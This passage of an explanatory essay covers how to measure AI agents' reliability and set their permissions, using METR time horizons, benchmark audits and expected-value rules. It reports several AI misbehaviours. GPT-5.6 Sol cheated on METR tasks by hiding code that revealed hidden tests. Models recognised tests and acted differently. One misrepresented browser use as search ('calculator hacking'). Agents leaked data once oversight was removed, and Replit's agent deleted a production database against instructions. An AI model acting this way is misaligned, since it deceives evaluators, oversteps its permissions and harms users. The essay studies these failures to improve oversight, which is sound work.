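Evidence from actual use also needs a record of how much the agent did, because a dangerous agent and a very busy one could both have ten incidents in a month. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with 479 occasions on which self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. The four manufacturers rank differently by total events than by events per mile. For an agent, the equivalent of a mile could be a tool call or an hour of work.

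### Time horizons

METR expresses an agent's ability as a length of time. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, the organisation had people attempt each task, with extra pay for speed or success. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. METR gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%.

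On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore shortened the horizon more than tenfold. The 50% figure is very uncertain. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, a LessWrong post, gives METR's 95% confidence interval as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

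A user who needs 99% can try to extend the curve. It assumes that whenever task length grows by a given factor, the odds of success shrink by a constant factor. For Opus 4.5, the odds go from 4 to 1 at 27 minutes to even at 4 hours 49 minutes, and a 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1. The table includes METR's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which come from a newer version of the task set. (A correction in March lowered METR's 50% horizons for recent models by up to 20%.)

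| Required success rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, METR's estimate | 4 h 49 min | 14 h 30 min |
| 80%, METR's estimate | 27 min | 1 h 3 min |
| 90%, extrapolated | About 7 min | About 14 min |
| 99%, extrapolated | About 7 seconds | About 9 seconds |

The 50% horizon tripled from one model to the next, while the extrapolated 99% horizon hardly changed. The 99% figures, in seconds, are only rough estimates because they depend on a handful of very short tasks, and a single odd failure among them can change the result a great deal. The curve also doesn't fit the underlying results closely. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that Opus 4.5 completed about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to sixteen.

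A 50% horizon of nearly five hours doesn't mean the agent is dependable on tasks of one hour, or even ten minutes. The 80% horizon of 27 minutes is a better warning, because tasks that need 99% reliability must on average be much shorter than that. But like accuracy, neither horizon distinguishes a model that always solves the same half of a set of tasks from one that solves each of them half the time. Someone who needs 99% reliability on invoices or migrations has to test the agent on those tasks, and by the rule of three that takes about 300 trials without a failure.

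The newest measurements provide even less evidence about high reliability. In spring 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR could measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people that long.

In June, METR could not settle on a 50% time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of the three robust. The lowest is the most relevant to decisions about permissions, since an agent that breaks the rules to finish a task has done something nobody authorised.

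## Do test results hold in real use?

A company that lets an agent migrate databases because it passed 96 of 100 trials assumes that the trials measured the right thing and that the agent will behave the same way on live systems. Both assumptions are often wrong. These errors don't always make an agent look better than it is, and users can correct for some of them.

### Faulty tasks and remembered answers

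SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each comes from a real issue in an open-source Python project. The agent receives the issue and the code, and passes if its fix satisfies tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. One problem's hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix fails unless the agent happens to choose the same name.

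The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 struggled with, where we'd expect more faults. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. This is still more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, once estimated.

Tests that reject correct fixes make an agent look worse than it is, which is the safer kind of error when deciding permissions. The audit also found that three models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes them look better than they are. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that was specified in the project's release notes but not in the problem.

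OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. A largely automated review found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, more than the share of sound tasks on either count, so the top model must have passed some broken tasks. Some of those passes were probably undeserved, since the engineers judged that in 9.4% of all tasks the most common fault was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

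These faults are a good reason not to base an agent's permissions on a public score. They are a weaker argument against testing in general, because OpenAI found them by reading the tasks and the agents' attempts, and a company can check its own tests the same way.

### Scores that depend on how cheating counts

A score can also depend on how evaluators treat cheating, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Each of the two lower estimates was also very uncertain.

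| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

A measurement that changes more than twentyfold with one scoring decision can't serve as a threshold for permissions. The cheating is still useful evidence for a developer deciding whether to grant wide access, because an agent that searches for hidden answers during a test might also use a password it finds in a project folder. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It cautions that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate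 may differ in another setting. Evaluators can at least report cheating separately from the success rate.

### Passing the tests and doing acceptable work

Even when a model passes a test without cheating, its work may fall short of what real use requires. In a study published in March, METR (2026) had four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 fixes written by five AI models, most of which had passed the automated tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each fix without knowing whether a person or a model had written it, though no fixes were merged.

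People can disagree about whether a fix is good enough, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore treated 68% as a full score, so a model whose fixes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their fixes than when automated tests did. Maintainers would not have merged about half the fixes that passed the tests. Some of these were only untidy, but others didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and those failures matter far more when deciding what permissions to give an agent.

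METR doesn't take this as proof that the models were incapable of better work, because they had only one attempt, while a human developer can revise a fix after feedback. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. But an agent that pushes code without review also gets a single attempt and no feedback. For a user deciding whether to allow that, the maintainers' verdict is probably a better guide than the automated score.

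### Different tools, data and supervision

A test score measures a model together with the software that runs it. *AlphaEval* (2026) tested agents on 94 tasks taken from companies' own production work. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 when it ran in Claude Code, but 53 in Codex. Scores by field ranged from 62 in technology research to 30 in human resources, so a company that wanted an agent for human resources work would expect too much if it relied on the average.

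Supervision matters too, and turning on auto-approve removes much of it. *AURA-Eval* (2026) put agents in risky scenarios, then changed one feature at a time. Of 86 cases that agents had handled safely, 45 became unsafe when the researchers removed oversight. In one scenario, models at first did not send customers' personal data outside the company, but they did once the user had approved sharing in advance and was no longer available. Agents' behavior varies from run to run, so some cases might have changed anyway. But only 14 of 78 safe cases became unsafe when the researchers changed the scale of the risk instead, so chance probably doesn't explain most of the 45. Before a company stops approving an agent's actions, it should test the agent without those approvals.

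Attackers are harder to reproduce in a test. A benchmark contains attacks that are already known, but a real attacker can study the agent and keep trying new ones. A good score shows resistance to known attacks. A company can find more by paying people to attack the agent, but the results still can't rule out an attack that nobody has tried.

The obvious way to address the other differences is to test the agent on the user's own tasks, with the tools and instructions it will have in real use. Finished work is an easy source of such tasks. A company could restore copies of its database from before each of last year's migrations, have the agent redo each migration several times, and compare the results with what its engineers produced. It would have to remove the later commits from the project's history so that the agent couldn't copy the engineers' solutions.

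Few teams seem to have their own benchmark. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 75% of the teams in its case studies had none and relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users. Five teams had built a benchmark, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

Private tasks match the real tools and data, and a model is much less likely to have seen the answers. But a small company may have done only 30 migrations, and it would take roughly 300 trials without a failure to show that the agent fails less than 1% of the time. Old tasks also can't include whatever will be new about the next one.

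### Models that recognise a test

Testing on realistic tasks is also useful because models can often tell an artificial test from real work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records in every group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`.

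Newer models seem to be better at telling tests from real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models. Given one test and one real conversation, the weakest model would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. Among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family scored highest.

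If a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, test results won't show how it behaves in real use. Suppose an agent leaks private data in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it recognises every test, evaluators will measure a 1% leak rate, while users will experience 5%. Running the same test 10,000 more times would make the 1% estimate more precise, but evaluators still wouldn't learn that the rate in real use is 5%.

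*SayDo* (2026), which tests language models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. This doesn't establish that suspicion made the model safer, and *SayDo* doesn't claim that suspicion systematically affects the outcome. The episodes that look most like tests may also be those where the danger is most obvious. In one episode, the model suspected a test and considered that the right answer might be to refuse, but still carried out the dangerous instruction.

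Experiments that alter a model's reasoning about being tested give stronger evidence, but their results conflict. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed this reasoning and less often when they inserted it. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models in which stated awareness had little effect on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found only a weak link between detecting a test and acting differently, though it examined that link closely in just one model. The size of the effect probably varies a lot between models.

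Reading a model's reasoning won't reliably show whether awareness of being tested affected a particular score. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on information about evaluations may behave more safely in tests without mentioning that they are being tested.

### Trial runs on real work

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by starting from real conversations. They removed the old model's last reply from each, had a new model write a replacement, and counted how often the new replies contained misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the resulting conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

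They could also compare the forecasts with what happened after release, which few studies of test results can do. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. They compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's standard evaluations, a set of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the standard evaluation in 7, which is hardly better than chance.

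The simulation did less well at forecasting exact rates. Its typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), but some errors were much larger. For example, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. They were more accurate than that assumption mainly where rates had changed a lot, which is where a company most needs a warning.

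Unlike a chat reply, an agent's tool calls can change things outside the conversation, so letting an untested agent repeat real work on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' results, and tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, past tool results, and read-only versions of network services. Another model was then shown pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. When the simulating model lacked this extra information, the figure was only 11.6%.

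A company can run a simpler version by giving the agent real requests, recording the tool calls it tries to make without executing them, and comparing those calls with what an employee did. If the agent would have deleted the wrong table, the company learns this without losing any data. But later calls depend on the results of earlier ones, so once the agent receives a made-up result, the rest of the session may differ from a real one. The method is therefore most informative about the first important action.

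Some situations are also hard to simulate realistically. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that many of the most serious risks arise in high-stakes tasks that nobody gives to models yet, so the task alone could give a model reason to treat it as a possible test. Realistic tests are much easier to build for ordinary work such as database migrations and refunds.

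### Rare failures and random audits

No realistic trial run can reveal every rare failure. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Safety engineers in other fields often aim for rates this low or lower. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below even 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

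Williams and colleagues suggest testing risky situations more often than they arise in practice and adjusting the estimate to match their real frequency. Suppose a certain failure can happen only when an agent deletes data, and one session in 1,000 involves a deletion. If the agent completes 300 deletion trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1% on deletions, and therefore below 1 in 100,000 across all sessions. Showing the same with randomly chosen sessions would take 300,000 trials.

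This works only if the evaluator knows where the failure can occur. Also, a user about to approve a deletion needs the failure rate for deletions, which could still be nearly 1 in 100 even though the overall figure is reassuring. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. The agent had been judged capable in internal assessments.

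Real use produces many more sessions than a company could afford to stage, and random audits of them provide evidence of an agent's reliability. Suppose a company auto-approves 6,000 actions a month, and an engineer thoroughly checks one in 20, chosen at random. If all 300 are correct, the error rate that month was probably below 1%, or below 2% if she would notice only half of the errors. These actions are real work, so there is no artificial test for the agent to recognise. The sample has to be random because complaints and suspicious-looking sessions can reveal errors but don't show how common they are.

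But auditors find an error only after the action has run, and if they check one action in 20, they will miss 95% of rare disasters. Audits are therefore better suited to actions that someone can still undo.

### Who does the testing

Much of the evidence on agents comes from their developers, who have an interest in good results. OpenAI used its own models, graders and private conversations in the simulation study, and Anthropic ran the experiment it cites in favour of its automated reviewer. A developer can mislead without falsifying anything, by choosing a favourable benchmark, tuning the software to it, or leaving a disappointing test unpublished.

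In the simulation study, Williams and colleagues partly guarded against this by fixing their GPT-5.4 forecasts before they looked at the actual rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release. They also published the 21-fold error on calculator hacking and the failure to beat the simplest baseline, which makes their favourable results more credible. But outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the conversations are private.

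Independent evaluators such as METR have less reason to overrate a product, but they often depend on the developer for access. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports that this review did not change the post's conclusions. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information.

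Evaluators can avoid this dependence by using public data, but the results are less accurate. When Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. They could still tell which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. That is enough for a rough check on a developer's claims, but probably not for deciding an agent's permissions.

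A company that tests an agent on tasks from its own business doesn't have to trust the vendor's figures. But its staff may also want the agent to pass, for instance if a manager has already promised savings from automation, so the people who write and grade the tests should preferably not be those who want the agent approved.

### Retesting when something changes

A company can more easily follow Pan and colleagues' rule to retest whatever a new model, prompt or tool might affect once it has its own set of tasks. A small set will reveal only a large decline. If an agent's success rate falls from 95% to 70%, about 35 runs of each version give a good chance of detecting it. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90%, which would double the failure rate, would take about 430 runs of each. Both figures assume independent runs, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

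Retesting only when a vendor announces a new model may also be too infrequent. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more within a single ChatGPT release than from one release to the next. Changes in the model's standing instructions and in what people asked for may partly explain this. A company often can't see when the instructions change, and it can't prevent people from asking for different things. But it can repeat some of its tests on a schedule, and use the random audits to notice when employees start giving the agent work that the tests don't cover.

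## How reliable must an agent be for a given action?

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is excellent for sorting email but far too high for deleting customer records. Before granting permission based on a test result, a user also has to consider how much damage a harmful action would do, how useful a harmless one would be, and whether a reviewer would notice the harm.

### Allow, ask or deny

Suppose an agent is about to make a tool call. Let *q* be the chance that the call is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, and *v* its value if it is not. If someone has to approve the call first, let *d* be the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful call and *c* the burden of asking, mostly time and broken concentration.

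If the agent acts without asking, the user gains *v* when the action is harmless and loses *L* when it isn't. On average, allowing the action is worth

*v*(1 − *q*) − *qL*.

If the agent asks, the reviewer stops a share *d* of the harmful actions, so asking is worth

*v*(1 − *q*) − *q*(1 − *d*)*L* − *c*.

Denying the action is worth 0. The user should choose whichever option is worth most. Asking is better than allowing when *qdL*, the expected loss that the reviewer prevents, is greater than *c*. If the reviewer approves everything, *d* is 0 and prompts take time without preventing any loss.

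In this invented example, *q* = 0.001, *v* = $20 and *c* = $0.50. The two catch rates, 13.6% for the paid testers and 89% for the automated reviewer, come from Anthropic's experiment.

| Loss if harmful | Allow | Ask, 13.6% catch rate | Ask, 89% catch rate | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $19.88 | $19.39 | $19.47 | $0 |
| $50,000 | −$30.02 | −$23.72 | $13.98 | $0 |

When the possible loss is $100, the user should allow the action, because a prompt costs fifty cents and even a good reviewer would prevent less than ten cents of expected loss. When the possible loss is $50,000, the expected loss from allowing the action is $50. The weaker reviewer reduces that only to $43.20, which is still more than the action is worth, so the user should deny it. The better reviewer reduces it to $5.50, which is less than the action is worth, so asking is worthwhile.

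With the weaker reviewer, the user should allow actions with a potential loss of up to about $3,700, ask about those up to about $22,500, and deny the rest. With the better reviewer, she should start asking at about $560 and deny only those above $177,000. A good reviewer therefore makes it worth checking smaller actions and permitting larger ones.

Both catch rates come from plainly dangerous commands, and reviewers will probably catch fewer harmful actions that look routine. In the $50,000 example, asking is better than denying only if the reviewer catches more than 61% of harmful actions.

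Solving for *q* instead shows how reliable the agent must be. The table keeps the same values for *v* and *c*.

| Loss if harmful | Catch rate | Allow if harm is rarer than | Otherwise ask if harm is rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 13.6% | 1 in 136 | 1 in 23 |
| $500 | 89% | 1 in 890 | 1 in 4 |
| $5,000 | 13.6% | 1 in 1,360 | 1 in 220 |
| $5,000 | 89% | 1 in 8,900 | 1 in 29 |
| $50,000 | 13.6% | 1 in 13,600 | 1 in 2,200 |
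| $50,000 | 89% | 1 in 89,000 | 1 in 280 |

If the loss is ten times as large, harm has to be ten times as rare before the agent can act alone. The agent must also be more reliable when a good reviewer is available, because asking the reviewer is then a better alternative.

### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers also refuse some harmless actions. If they refuse a share *f* of them, asking costs a further *v*(1 − *q*)*f*. In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed every action refused about 6% of the actions their tasks required. At that rate, wrong refusals would cost $1.20 per prompt in the example, more than twice the cost of the prompt itself.

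Denying an action isn't always worth 0 either. The user may do the job herself and get most of its value, or she may miss a deadline.

The rule also treats each prompt separately, but approval fatigue means that a trivial prompt can make the user less attentive to a serious one later. If a user answers many prompts, the agent should therefore ask about fewer small matters than the rule suggests.

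An agent can also prompt people less often by first trying to resolve its uncertainty itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can either search for missing information or ask a person. In one example, the agent should ask immediately if asking imposes little burden, but only after six failed searches if the burden is the highest considered. An agent that is unsure whether it can safely delete a file could likewise look for a backup before asking anyone.

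### Earlier versions of the rule

The choice between acting, asking and doing nothing predates language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in between, and opened the calendar and filled in the details if it was high.

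Horvitz derived the thresholds by comparing the expected utility of each option. In the symbols used here, acting is better than doing nothing when the chance that the action is harmless exceeds *L*/(*L* + *v*). For an action worth $20, the threshold is 83% if the potential loss is $100 and 99.96% if it is $50,000. The thresholds also change with circumstances. An unwanted calendar window bothers someone more when they are concentrating on another task, so LookOut should be more certain before opening one then.

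Horvitz's model has no catch rate, which hardly matters for LookOut because people generally know whether they want to schedule a meeting. They are much less likely to know whether a shell command is safe.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends Horvitz's approach to agents built on language models and adds two limits that no expected benefit can override. First, the agent needs verified authorisation for the action. If its permission is uncertain, it may ask but not act. A user's acceptance of earlier suggestions doesn't count as permission. Second, the probability of a severe loss must stay below a fixed cap.

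The first limit matters because an action can be both profitable and unauthorised. Finding a cheaper supplier doesn't give an agent the right to sign a contract with it, however good the deal. The second matters because a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $50,000 has the same average cost as a certain loss of $50. A large company can treat them as equal, but a firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $50,000 can't.

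### Risk over many actions

Even a small risk adds up when an agent repeats an action. If each action has an independent chance *q* of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in *n* actions is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

For *q* = 0.001 and 1,000 actions, the chance of at least one harm is 63%. Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the loss. If each harm costs $100, the 1,000 actions produce about $20,000 in value and an expected $100 in damage, so the user has little reason to worry.

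If a harm would cost $15,000 and no reviewer is available, the rule still favours allowing each action over denying it, by $4.98. Over 1,000 actions, the expected profit is nearly $5,000, but there is a 26% chance of two or more harms, which would cost at least $30,000 and leave the user with a net loss of about $10,000 or more. A company that runs millions of such actions can rely on the average, but a small firm may prefer to keep the chance of any harm in 1,000 actions below 5%, which would require a harm rate below about 1 in 19,500.

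The 63% figure also holds only if failures are independent. If they share a cause, such as a wrong exchange rate applied to every invoice, most runs will cause no harm, but a bad run may contain 1,000 errors. The expected loss can be the same either way, but failures with a shared cause are much more dangerous to a firm with limited savings.

For this reason, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats the number of steps between human checkpoints as a multiplier on the chance of harm. At *q* = 0.001, an agent checked every 50 actions has about a 5% chance of causing harm before the next check. More frequent checks can stop a shared fault after 50 bad invoices instead of 1,000, though they don't make any single action safer.

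### Rating the stakes

Few users can estimate the loss from every possible tool call, so researchers have proposed ratings as a substitute. In *SoK*, a survey of research on trust and authorisation in agents, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) rate an action on three scales: confidentiality (how sensitive the data are), irreversibility (how hard it would be to restore the earlier state) and reach (how far the effects could spread). The action's risk is the highest of the three scores.

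They then divide a trust score by this risk. If the ratio is high, the agent acts alone. If it is moderate, the agent asks first, and if it is low, the agent may not act. The trust score combines estimates such as how reliable the agent's sources and tools are, so it is different from how much a user trusts the agent.

Taking the maximum keeps a low score on one scale from offsetting a high score on another. An agent that emails an administrator's password to one outsider reaches only one person, so an average would make the leak look moderate. But the maximum can be a poor guide to expected loss, as these invented scores and losses show.

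| Action | Confidentiality | Irreversibility | Reach | Maximum | Loss if wrong | Expected loss at *q* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the only copy of a scratch file | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | $5 | $0.005 |
| Email the customer list outside the firm | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | $50,000 | $50 |
| Change settings on the live website | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | $1,000 | $1 |

Using the maximum gives the scratch file the same rating as the customer list and a higher rating than the live website, because irreversibility counts in full even when what is lost is nearly worthless. And because only the highest score counts, an action that scores 0.6 on all three scales gets a lower rating than one that scores 0.7 on one and 0 on the others, although the first may well do more damage.

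Shi and colleagues deliberately leave likelihood out of the risk rating. The trust score could make up for this, but dividing it by the risk rating makes poor use of it. Suppose the trust score is the chance that the action is harmless. If that chance rises from 99% to 99.9%, the expected loss falls by 90%, but the ratio rises by less than 1%. Permissions for serious actions often depend on such differences. The ratio also leaves out the action's value.

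The thresholds are also hard to apply consistently. In one of the survey's examples, an advertisement contains hidden text that instructs the agent to transfer money. The scores give a ratio of 0.027, far below the threshold of 1.5. Under the survey's rule, the system should block the transfer, but in the example it asks the user whether to proceed.

The maximum is more useful as a first screen. If an action scores high on any scale, someone should estimate the loss before granting permission. That estimate needs the size of the harm, the number of people or records affected, and the share of the damage the firm could undo. *AURA-Eval* separates the first two. Leaked credentials are equally sensitive whether one person or a thousand receive them, but the scale of the leak differs. It also distinguishes technical from practical reversibility. For example, a company can restore a deleted customer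 record but can't undo the effect of an insulting email on the customer who read it.

Actions can also be partly reversible. *POLAR* (2026), a method for preventing risky tool calls, gives full credit to an action that another action can reverse, and less to one that the user can only compensate for at a loss. Some actions get credit only while a condition holds, as when a customer can cancel an order until it ships. An action gets no credit if it permanently uses something up or has effects outside the system.

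All these ratings should apply to a particular call, because a tool's name is a poor guide to the stakes. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) puts a deletion tool in a higher risk tier when the request has no filter, since the call could then delete everything.

### Lowering the loss instead of the failure rate

A user who wants to give an agent more freedom can wait for a more reliable agent or make the current one's mistakes less harmful. Backups, spending caps and sandboxes lower *L*, but they don't change *q*, because the agent is just as likely to make the mistake.

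Suppose the $50,000 action from the example is a database migration. A backup costs $1 per migration and lets the firm recover from a bad one for $200 in staff time. With the backup, allowing the migration is worth $18.78, compared with $13.98 for asking a reviewer who catches 89% of harmful actions. The agent can therefore carry out the migration alone, whereas without the backup the user should deny it or send it for review.

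That assumes the backup works. If one restore in ten fails, the average loss from a bad migration rises from $200 to $5,180, and allowing the migration is worth $13.80, slightly less than asking the good reviewer. The firm should therefore practise restoring a backup before relying on it to widen an agent's permissions.

Each control limits only some kinds of loss.

| Control | Loss it limits | Loss it doesn't limit |
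|---|---|---|
| Tested backup | Deleted or corrupted data | Leaked data, emails already sent, downtime during the restore |
| Daily spending cap | Money paid out | Harm that costs no money directly |
| Sandbox without network access | Leaks and damage to other systems | Mistakes in work that someone later copies out |

Caps on totals also limit the risk that builds up over many actions. An agent limited to $100 per purchase can still waste $100,000 in 1,000 purchases. Adding a daily cap of $300 limits the loss to $300 before someone checks the account the next morning, even if every purchase is a mistake.

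*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends nesting such limits, from a sandbox around the process to restrictions on files, networks, request rates and budgets. According to the paper, OpenAI's Codex can work without asking in "full-auto" mode because the sandbox limits the damage it can do.

The limits also have drawbacks. A migration in a sandbox can neither damage nor update the live database, so the sandbox reduces *v* as well as *L* until someone applies the result. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. This gives users a reason to loosen the limits over time. If they do so without reassessing the loss, the permissions they have granted will be based on protection that no longer exists.

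### A policy for a small firm

A 12-person online shop might use an agent to answer customers' email and maintain the shop's code. The owner can't calculate an expected value for every tool call, so she can sort the calls into a few classes and decide what evidence each class needs.

By the rule of three, *n* trials without a failure suggest that *q* is below about 3/*n*. Allowing is better than asking when *q* is below *c*/(*dL*), so the owner needs about 3*dL*/*c* trials. If a prompt costs $0.50 and she catches as few harmful actions as Anthropic's testers, that comes to about 80 trials for every $100 at stake. (The trials also have to show that allowing is better than denying, but here that takes fewer of them.)

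| Class | Examples | Starting permission | Evidence needed to stop asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and drafting | Read the code and the shared inbox, write draft replies, edit code in a sandbox | Allow | A test showing that the agent can't send data out or reach live systems |
| Changes the firm can undo | Archive email, rename files, update the test website | Ask | About 80 clean trials per $100 at stake, and a successful restore |
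| Changes outsiders can see | Answer customers, share files, publish code | Ask | The same number of trials for each narrow kind of action, and a limit on daily volume |
| Losses the firm can't undo or afford | Export the customer list, pay a new supplier, delete data without a backup, change who has access | Deny | None: a person does it through an account the agent can't use |

The first three classes resemble the lower tiers in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, which distinguishes between reading, private and reversible changes, and changes that others can see. Reading belongs in the lowest class only if the agent cannot pass on what it reads. Shi and colleagues point out that an agent with permission to read email could summarise meeting notes or extract password reset links.

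Evidence of reliability can't move an action out of the last class, because a good record doesn't make a ruinous loss acceptable. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* argues that when a harm is irreversible and exceeds what an organisation will accept, detecting it or trying to reverse it is not enough. Either the agent must be unable to take the action, or the action must go through a separate process with its own authorisation. The owner can still move an action to another class by changing the circumstances. For example, deleting old orders belongs in the second class once she has a tested backup.

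The owner should extend the agent's permissions one narrow kind of action at a time. Suppose the shop answers 20 questions a day about delivery dates, and a wrong answer costs about $100 in refunds and goodwill. She needs about 80 correct answers before letting the agent answer these alone, and she can check that many in four days. If a badly handled complaint can lose a customer worth $2,000, she needs more than 1,600 trials on complaints. At five complaints a week, that would take over six years, so the agent should keep drafting those replies for her approval.

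The trials are evidence of reliability only if she checks each answer against the order records. Even then, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 on ordinary mail doesn't apply to attacks, since anyone can email the shop and an attacker can design a message to make the agent fail. Software outside the model should enforce the limits of the permission. For instance, it could let the agent reply only to the customer who wrote, about that customer's own order, and without attachments.

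Each permission should expire, perhaps after three months, so that the owner has to decide again whether the agent still needs it. Wang and colleagues found that clicking "always allow" keeps widening an agent's permissions, and that the products they examined offer no principled way to narrow them again. They attribute the deletion of a production database by Replit's agent to excessive permissions, because its sandbox settings gave it write access to live systems during a development task.

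Permissions should also narrow before they expire if the evidence for them no longer holds. Pan and colleagues recommend stronger responses to more severe detected risks, starting with extra logging and moving up to pausing the agent, asking a person, blocking the action or isolating the system. For the shop, that could mean the following:

- **A minor mistake.** The agent goes back to asking about that kind of action. After one failure, the upper limit on *q* is about 4.7/*n* instead of 3/*n*, so the delivery replies need about 130 checked trials, including the failed one, before they can run alone again.
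- **A serious harm or an attempt to get around a limit.** The owner suspends everything except reading and drafting, because the cause may affect other kinds of action too.
- **A new model, tool or set of instructions.** The agent asks again wherever the change could matter, until it passes new trials.
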